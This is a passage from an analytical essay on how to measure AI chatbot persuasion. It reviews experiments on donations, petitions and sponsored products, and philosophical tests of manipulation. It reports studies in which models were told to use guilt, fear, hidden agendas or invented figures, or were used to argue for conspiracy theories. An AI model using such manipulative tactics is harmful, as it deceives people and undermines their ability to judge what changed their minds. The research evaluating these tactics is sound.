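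Claude raised the share of people who gave by 6.0 percentage points over the canvassers, and it also raised the average gift among those who gave. The comparison of average gifts is weaker evidence, because the people Claude persuaded to give may differ from those a canvasser persuaded.

In September 2026, about four and a half months after most of these conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and the same choice. They found no detectable effect on donations. People may have forgotten the arguments, or they may still have thought well of the charity but felt they had already contributed enough.

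The donations also can't show why people gave. Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to persuade only by explaining what individual donations achieve. Yet participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven routes to giving that the researchers asked about, including anticipated regret. The gap was 10.3 points for information about impact, but 15.0 for helping people form a concrete plan to give and 12.6 for leading them through small commitments. People are poor at naming what influenced them, and someone who liked the conversation may have rated it higher on everything. Still, the ratings give no reason to assume that people gave only because their beliefs about the charity changed.

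### Measuring belief and action together

To find out whether belief and action move together, researchers have to measure both in the same experiment. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did this in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website. Participants also rated their support for the petition on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation.

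Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people could also donate part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversations raised donations by 8p. Average support for the petitions also rose, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

Belief and action therefore moved in the same direction on average, but the conversations that raised support most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to raise support but produced the fewest extra signatures (16.2 points). Letting it combine all the strategies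 produced the most (23.7 points).

These correlations are less conclusive than they look. With 15 data points, the 95% interval around 0.05 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight it is wider. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which would make a correlation hard to detect. Finally, a correlation across strategies doesn't show how individuals behaved, so the people whose support rose most could still have been the most likely to sign.

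Support rose mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues checked that support hadn't risen less among existing supporters merely because they had no room left on the scale. Much of the effect on signing seems to have come from getting people to act on a view they already held.

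Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind also measured both outcomes in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side of a policy question, one of two investment funds or one of two health supplements. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt and fear. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the comparison measures what the AI added to one-sided information.

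After giving a second rating, participants could take a step that required only their time, either signing a petition on the policy or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. They could then give up some of their bonus to donate to a campaign group, back their investment choice or try the supplement. The table compares the manipulative version of Gemini with the cards.

| Subject | Changed sides | Signed or asked for advice | Committed money |
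| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public policy | 49% vs 31% | 40% vs 34% | 15% vs 12% |
| Finance | 65% vs 35% | 20% vs 17% | 62% vs 52% |
| Health | 55% vs 46% | 21% vs 20% | 11% vs 10% |

The figures for changing sides cover only people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. Gemini changed more minds than the cards did on all three subjects, but it clearly increased signing only for public policy and spending only for finance. Some of the smaller differences could be real effects that the studies were too small to detect.

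The petition result partly repeats the belief result, because Akbulut and colleagues showed each person only a petition that matched their final opinion, then counted signatures for the side that the AI or the cards had favoured. Suppose 40% of people will sign any petition they agree with. Among people who started on the other side, 31% switched after reading the cards and 49% after talking with Gemini, so about 12% and 20% would sign for their new side. The difference would count as a change in behaviour, although nobody had become more willing to sign petitions they agreed with.

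The investment result has a different problem, which is that investing made sense even for people who expected their strategy to fail. American participants could keep an extra $1 or invest it, and they understood that it might double, stay the same or halve. Someone who saw a 40% chance of doubling and a 60% chance of halving would still expect to end up with $1.10 by investing. Participants learned only at the end that the funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented.

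### Reasons for acting other than belief

A simple model shows why the same donation can follow from different changes in a person's mind. Suppose someone gives £1 to a charity if

b × V + g > £1

Here b is how likely they think the donation is to help, V is what helping would be worth to them, and g is the effect of other motives, such as guilt, social pressure or a habit of giving when asked. At first, b is 30%, V is £1.50 and g is zero. The left side is then 45p, so they keep the money.

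If a chatbot raises b from 30% to 70%, the total is £1.05 and they donate. If it leaves b at 30% but makes them feel guilty enough to add 60p, the total is again £1.05 and they donate. If it raises b from 30% to 60%, the total is 90p, so they keep the money even though their belief in the charity has doubled.

A control group accounts for guilt and habits that people had before the conversation, but not for guilt that the conversation creates. Making the action more expensive doesn't solve this problem, because people sometimes pay a lot to stop feeling guilty. A scoring rule avoids most of the problem by setting the reward for accuracy in advance, so people's beliefs are their main reason to give one number over another.

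The petition experiments suggest that people's actions can change with hardly any change in their beliefs. All eight strategies in the second experiment raised signing by at least 16 points, including one that asked people to imagine regretting it if they did nothing. But some strategies had no significant effect on support for the petition, and the smallest estimate was 0.02 standard deviations.

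Whether guilt gets people to act is less clear. In the Google DeepMind studies, people were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action Gemini was promoting when it had appealed to guilt or fear. But Gemini may have used these appeals when people were already resisting, so the result doesn't show that the appeals backfire.

The health results show how belief can change without a change in behavior. A participant can come to think that one sleep supplement is better than another and still not want to take either. Others may agree with a petition but not sign it because they don't want campaign emails. A researcher who counted only purchases or signatures would miss what these people believe.

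Shopping seems like a better case for reading beliefs from choices, because people buy things for themselves. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had AI models steer people towards sponsored products and then offered them cash instead of the product they had picked. The people the AI had steered valued their choices at least as much as people who had seen the sponsored products without persuasion. If they had picked a product only to go along with the AI, they should have been quick to take the cash. This is good evidence that they wanted the product, but not that they had an accurate view of it. The choice-blindness experiments also showed that people can come to favour an option because they think they chose it.

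To separate belief from pressure more directly, researchers could pay participants after the conversation for accurate answers to a checkable question, such as how much of the charity's income reaches its programmes, before offering them the chance to donate. If donations rose while the paid answers stayed the same, a changed belief about where the money goes couldn't explain the increase.

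## Whether these measures can replace a person's own endorsement

A participant who has lowered their rating of the tax-cut claim from 80 to 60 might bet money on the new rating, which is good evidence that they believe it. But a change of mind passes the endorsement test if the person would still accept it after being told truthfully what caused it, and the bet doesn't show whether they would.

To endorse a change in belief, a participant needs a true account of how it happened. Someone who approves of the change because they wrongly think employment figures persuaded them hasn't endorsed it. The participant also has to accept the method of persuasion, so it isn't enough to ask only "Do you still think so?" in a survey.

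### Where the test comes from

The philosopher Bernard Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, proposed a similar test for beliefs about political power. The test is whether people at the bottom of a hierarchy who believe it is just would give up that belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Williams imagines them first realizing that they believe it only because members of the more powerful group taught them to. They then see that these teachers get their authority from the hierarchy itself. The teachers also benefit from the hierarchy, which is a good explanation of why they would call it just even if it weren't. Anyone who sees all this has no reason left to take the teachers' word for it.

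A belief isn't discredited just because someone learned it from a powerful person. Children learn geography partly because they have to go to school, but their teachers have no obvious reason to teach false geography, and the lessons also give them ideas for other ways to find out the same facts.

Williams saw that almost any belief will pass if people judge its history by everything they currently believe. If they use an outsider's standards instead, the test adds little to the outsider's opinion. Both problems also apply to chatbots. To avoid them, Williams starts from people's current beliefs and imagines them criticising those beliefs step by step.

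Christman's condition, which the revolutionary with the suppressed memory fails, also requires that the reflection itself be free of anything that determines its result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that left little room for questions. The earlier version that Mele quotes includes the same requirement.

Williams and Christman both ask whether people would keep a belief or trait. The endorsement test for persuasion is stricter, because participants fail it if they keep the belief but condemn how they were persuaded.

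### Hidden influence and faulty reasoning

Other definitions of manipulation don't depend on what the person thinks of the influence afterwards. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines it as hidden influence that subverts someone's power to make decisions. Under this definition, researchers can look for manipulation by checking what people noticed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, for example, an AI openly tried to steer people towards sponsored books, and only 22.3% of them reported any bias.

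The usual objection is that some manipulation is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows that the teenager is pressuring them.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, focuses on the result manipulators want, which is to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something of little relevance, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. A chatbot that knowingly invents an employment figure would be manipulating people even if it told them it was trying to persuade them. But this account doesn't easily cover nagging either, since a nagged parent may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions.

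A related view, that manipulation bypasses reason, is either too narrow or too broad, depending on what "bypasses" means. Hardly any influence bypasses reason completely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Counting every influence that isn't rational would include too much, such as graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, which few people would call manipulative even though a smoker may learn nothing new from them.

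The endorsement test will sometimes disagree with all of these accounts. A smoker may be grateful for the guilt trip that made them quit, and a proud participant may disown a fair argument because it came from a machine. The test therefore can't define manipulation, but it does measure whether people accept what happened to them, which is worth knowing separately. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence before they conclude that manipulative technology undermines people's autonomy. If Christman is right about autonomy, whether people disown the results would be part of that evidence.

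### Reporting a cause and judging it

Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study and the experiments that followed it cast doubt on people's reports of what influenced them, so a participant who says "the employment figures convinced me" may be wrong about the cause. These experiments leave open whether people can sensibly judge a cause once somebody else has established it, as a participant does by saying "if those figures were invented, I don't accept the change."

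Christman makes a similar distinction about citizens who speak up for their political values. People have epistemic authority if they know their own values best, and normative authority if they are entitled to speak for those values. Someone who badly misunderstands their own motives may have little epistemic authority and still be the right person to say what they stand for.

An experiment can identify what caused a belief change without relying on participants' own explanations. Suppose conversations that include a particular employment figure lower belief by 12 points on average, and otherwise identical conversations without it lower belief by 4. Researchers can truthfully tell participants that the figure accounts for about 8 points on average, but not how much of any one participant's change came from it.

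Researchers can be surer of facts about the conversation, such as the chatbot's instructions and which of its claims were false, but the tactics it used are hard to identify. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface that labels a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation. When two of the researchers tried labelling 100 replies from the text alone, their agreement was only moderate, between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The team instead had the chatbot write down its intended tactic before each reply and took the labels from that. Companies that deploy chatbots could keep such records, but outside researchers usually won't have them. The records also don't show whether a tactic worked.

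Verdicts have problems too. People are bad at predicting their reactions, as shown by the Trump supporters who wrongly predicted they would leave him if he was convicted, so researchers should tell participants what happened and see what they do, instead of asking them to imagine finding out. A participant may also say "I reject it" mainly to express annoyance at having been tricked, which would be another case of response substitution.

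Reflection can mislead people too. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, which Christman discusses, Jude is in love with his cousin Sue while still married to someone else. When he reflects on his feelings, he decides they are only friendly concern, but his jealousy shows otherwise. A participant who takes pride in being hard to persuade might likewise disown a change of belief they had good reason to make.

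### Which questions the measures can answer

For several questions, a person's own word is the weaker evidence and researchers can do without it.

| Question | Best available measure | Can it replace the person's word? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Did beliefs change, and by how much? | Ratings compared with a control group's | Yes, for a group's average |
| Did the change last? | A delayed retest of both groups | Yes, for a group's average |
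| Did beliefs move towards the truth? | An answer key | Yes, if the key is right |
| Will people act on the change? | Signatures, purchases or donations | Yes, for that action |
| Were the reasons good? | Fact-checks, and experiments that remove or alter an argument | Partly |
| Does the person accept the method? | Their verdict after learning the truth | No |
| Is a new moral view correct? | None | Neither the measures nor the person's word can settle it |

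If comparison with a control group shows an average drop of 10 points, participants who insist that nothing changed don't refute it. Any one of them may be right about themselves, but if every participant says this, some must be wrong.

A participant's reasons for changing their mind are harder to assess. The same accurate employment figures might persuade one participant who understands why they count against the claim and another who is impressed that they have two decimal places. Both conversations would pass a fact-check, and removing the figures from other people's conversations would show only that the figures mattered on average, so neither test would distinguish the two participants. Researchers could change the figures so that they no longer bear on the claim but look just as impressive. That would show how common each kind of reader is, but not which kind a particular participant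 was.

Behaviour can hint at whether someone accepts a method. People who keep going to a chatbot for advice after learning how it operates may not mind its methods, or they may dislike them but stay because the alternatives are worse or they can't be bothered to switch, as people do with plenty of services.

### Four changes of mind

Suppose the claim about the tax cut is false, and the remark about gullible people moved the participant from 80 to 60. When the participant learns that the chatbot made the remark up, they disown the change. They shouldn't necessarily return to 80, because learning this gives them no evidence that the claim is true, but they should look at the evidence again. A researcher should record both that the belief became more accurate and that the participant rejects how it changed, rather than average the two into a single score.

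Suppose a chatbot persuades someone with a careful argument from the best evidence available, and the conclusion later turns out to be wrong, as often happens with early studies of a medical treatment. The person learns exactly how the chatbot persuaded them and says they would want it to do the same again. Their endorsement is reasonable even though the belief is false. It's a mistake to treat the endorsement as evidence for the belief, or the error as evidence of manipulation.

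Asking for a person's endorsement is harder when the chatbot left out relevant facts. GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories somewhat even when instructed to use only accurate arguments. A person told only that "the chatbot gave you true facts" might well endorse the change without knowing how the chatbot selected them. If researchers add the missing facts, they also correct the belief, and it becomes difficult to tell whether the person is judging the method or reacting to new evidence. A reasonable compromise is to tell the person that the chatbot omitted facts that pointed the other way, and ask for their verdict before revealing those facts.

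In another case, someone's rating goes from 80 to 60 and is still 60 six months later, but they say it has always been 60. The students who read about spanking made errors like this, and most of the people who had read ChatGPT's moral advice said they would have given the same answer without it. The record proves the person whose rating changed wrong about their old rating, but they could still be right that the chatbot had no influence.

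People can't endorse or reject a change they don't think happened. After participants give their new rating, researchers could show them the old one and ask, "If the chatbot did cause this change, would you accept how it did so?" Someone who still refuses to consider the possibility has neither endorsed nor rejected the change, so counting them as a pass or a failure would be a guess.

Moral beliefs are the hardest case. Say a person's agreement that it is acceptable to raise animals for food falls from 70 to 40 after talking with a chatbot. A control group, a retest and a change in what the person buys could establish that the shift is real. The person then learns how the chatbot argued and accepts it. There is still no answer key for checking whether 40 is closer to the truth than 70, and the person's approval can't replace one, because people have sincerely endorsed terrible moral views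 after long reflection.

Williams grants that people disagree about which methods of inquiry lead to true moral beliefs, but he thinks they can still identify some bad grounds for holding one. If someone accepts a moral claim only because a more powerful party got them to, and that party benefits, then learning this removes their reason for accepting it. Suppose a company's chatbot convinces users that it is fair for companies to sell their personal data, and the users have no other reason to think so. They should drop the belief once they learn that the company caused it and benefits from it, even if no one has shown that selling the data is unfair.

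### The new belief helps to judge the change

The main objection to the endorsement test is that the person judging already has the new belief. Someone who now thinks the tax cut failed will tend to see the chatbot that told them so as helpful. People in the conspiracy experiments rated a model's arguments highly while it was making things up, and people in the choice-blindness experiments argued for answers they had never given. At the extreme, a chatbot could persuade someone that flattery is a fair way to change minds, then flatter them, and they would approve.

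Williams worried about the same circularity. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, reads a later version of Williams's principle as a rule against circular justification, under which rulers can't justify their power by pointing to acceptance that the same power produced. Aytac thinks this rule is too broad. Some people may accept a state's authority because its power over others has become part of their own identity, and Aytac doesn't think this means the state dominates them. Similarly, circularity is a reason to give a persuaded person's approval less weight, but it doesn't show that the chatbot did anything wrong.

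Judging the change by the person's old point of view wouldn't be neutral either. Someone who is sure that a tax cut worked will be suspicious of any method that could convince them otherwise. Good teaching also changes the standards by which pupils judge it, and many people are glad of lessons they resented when they were twelve.

One way around the problem, still only a proposal, is to ask people a week before the study which methods they would accept from a chatbot trying to change their minds, such as accurate but one-sided facts, emotional stories, flattery or invented figures. Researchers could later compare the answers with what the chatbot did. The new belief can't have influenced the answers, because it didn't exist yet. But people might approve of "emotional stories" in general and object to the one they got, and the questions might make them more wary.

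Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants the chatbot's instructions before the conversation. These participants rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale than those who had seen only a label saying that the content was AI-generated. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it. The chatbot still moved them towards its position. On average, then, people can be influenced by a method while thinking worse of it, and a study that measured only one of these effects would have missed the other.

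People can know about a method without consenting to it. Nobody asked these participants whether they agreed to the instructions, and they had to exchange at least two rounds of messages before they could move on. The card also revealed several things at once, any of which could have caused the disapproval.

Researchers could also give outside readers the transcript and a true account of the chatbot's instructions, then ask whether the method was fair. Half of these readers should start out agreeing with the chatbot and half disagreeing, because people are more forgiving of tactics that serve their own side. The transcript may persuade some readers too, so it would be safer to have them rate the claim before and after reading it. Their judgments would be useful evidence about whether the method is defensible, but couldn't show that the participant accepts it. This too is still a proposal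 in AI persuasion research. Smith and colleagues asked their own participants whether the chatbot's hidden aim was morally wrong, but didn't report the answers.

### Telling a random half the truth

The most direct experiment would tell a random half of the persuaded participants how the chatbot had changed their minds, and then have everyone rate the claim again. A control group that never had the persuasive conversation would give ratings at the same times. Researchers could then work out

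share surviving disclosure = effect among people who know ÷ effect among people who don't

The ratio is hard to interpret alone, because people may back away from any persuasion once they learn that somebody planned it. The experiment therefore needs an honest method for comparison. These figures are invented:

| Method | Effect if not told | Effect if told | Points lost | Share surviving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
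| Accurate figures | −12 | −10 | 2 | 83% |
| Flattery | −12 | −6 | 6 | 50% |

Here, learning that the chatbot was meant to persuade accounts for about 2 of the points lost in the second row, and the flattery accounts for the other 4.

Flattery makes a better test than invented figures because telling people that the chatbot flattered them gives them no evidence about the tax cut. Learning that a figure was false does give them evidence, so they should revise their rating even if they don't mind what the chatbot did. In either case, researchers should also ask whether the method was acceptable.

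Three existing studies come close to this design. Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice while it secretly pushed them towards a harmful belief. After three turns, the interface began labelling the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives for 238 randomly chosen participants. Those participants moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, while the other 250 moved 15.3 points.

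The labels appeared in the middle of the conversation, so they probably prevented persuasion more than they undid it. Participants who saw them could argue back, but they showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. The labels changed what participants ended up believing, but their confidence in their answers still rose by about 11 points, as it did in the group that saw no labels.

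At the end, Smith and colleagues told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim and asked them to rate its advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among people who hadn't seen the labels. But the researchers didn't ask people to rate the belief again. Participants may have decided the advice was bad but kept believing what they had learned from it.

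*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured the same choice twice. Participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1, and they could reconsider after the researchers told them which books the system had been promoting. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book at first. That share dropped by about 5 percentage points where the AI had actively persuaded people, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. The drop was 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant, among people who had used an ordinary search page with sponsored results at the top.

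The researchers describe these as choices that people largely sustained, and for most people that's right. But only 61.2% of the main persuasion group had picked a promoted book, and if only they changed their minds, the drop among them would have been about 8 points. The share also fell by 5.0 points in the group whose books carried "Sponsored" labels, which is puzzling because they knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some of the books, so the debriefing told them less that was new. Perhaps they hadn't taken in the labels, or hearing the word "manipulation" put them off. No group made the choice twice without learning anything in between, so it's also possible that a few people simply preferred the dollar on second thoughts.

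Keeping the book doesn't mean accepting the method either. Someone can be furious about the sales pitch and still want to read the novel.

In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, participants received a notice about false information and then a rebuttal. An extra belief rating between the two would have shown the effect of the notice alone, though researchers would still have needed some people who hadn't yet read the notice to compare against.

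Ethics committees may object to keeping the truth from half the participants, but a delay of a few minutes would be enough. Everyone has the conversation and gives a second rating. Half the participants then learn the truth while the others do an unrelated task. Everyone gives a third rating, and the second group learns the truth immediately afterwards. Researchers should also ask people what persuaded them before revealing anything. In the interviews for *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), researchers revealed a chatbot's strategies in stages so that they could first record how participants had understood the conversation.

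### Moral questions

Researchers can find out whether people's moral views respond to the things that ought to matter even without knowing which views are correct. One way is to have a model argue both sides equally well, with each person randomly assigned to read one side. If both arguments move people equally far toward the side argued, their views depend on which side the model happened to take. Krügel and colleagues tested a simple version of this with ChatGPT's moral advice, and people's judgements tended to follow the side they had read.

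Evidence from factual questions suggests that the more persuasive side doesn't necessarily have the better case. GPT-4o without its usual safeguards moved people about as far when it argued for conspiracy theories as when it argued against them, even though nearly all the theories were false. Comparing the persuasiveness of two sides can barely identify the truth on questions with known answers, so it shouldn't be used to decide moral questions, which have no answer key. It is also difficult to ensure that both sides are argued with equal skill. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral dilemmas, models won more often when they defended views they had expressed earlier, so a difference in persuasiveness could come from the model's own leanings.

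Researchers could also score the accuracy of the factual beliefs that a moral view depends on. Someone's opinion of the death penalty may depend partly on whether they think it deters murder and how often they think courts convict innocent people. If a conversation raises their support by 15 points and also makes their estimate of wrongful convictions much less accurate, that is a good reason to distrust the change, whatever the right view of the death penalty is. If their factual beliefs become more accurate, the change has passed one check, but two people with identical factual beliefs can still disagree about whether the state should kill anyone. In Krügel and colleagues' dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five, the story supplies the facts, so there are no factual beliefs to score.

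A third option is to swap good arguments for bad ones. One random group would read a sound argument for a moral position, and another would read one of the same length and tone that contradicts itself or assumes its conclusion. People on both sides of a moral dispute can recognise these faults. If the sound argument moves people by 8 points and the faulty one by 7, most of the effect comes from something other than the quality of the reasoning. If the figures are 8 and 1, people were paying attention to the argument, though they could still have reached the wrong conclusion, because a valid argument can start from a false moral premise. The conspiracy dialogues included a test of this kind on factual beliefs, in the version that left out counterevidence. For moral views, both this swap and the scoring of factual beliefs remain proposals.

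With random assignment, researchers could also use a simpler disclosure, telling participants that a coin toss decided which side the chatbot took. In Williams's terms, the coin toss fully explains why the chatbot defended that position, so the chatbot's support is no evidence for it. The quality of the arguments is unchanged. Participants who relied on the chatbot's apparent conviction should therefore move back toward their earlier view, while those convinced by the arguments have no reason to. Unlike a notice that the chatbot lied, this disclosure doesn't indicate which side is right, so it should work even on questions where nobody knows the answer. The study would still need a comparison group that learned about the coin toss a few minutes later.
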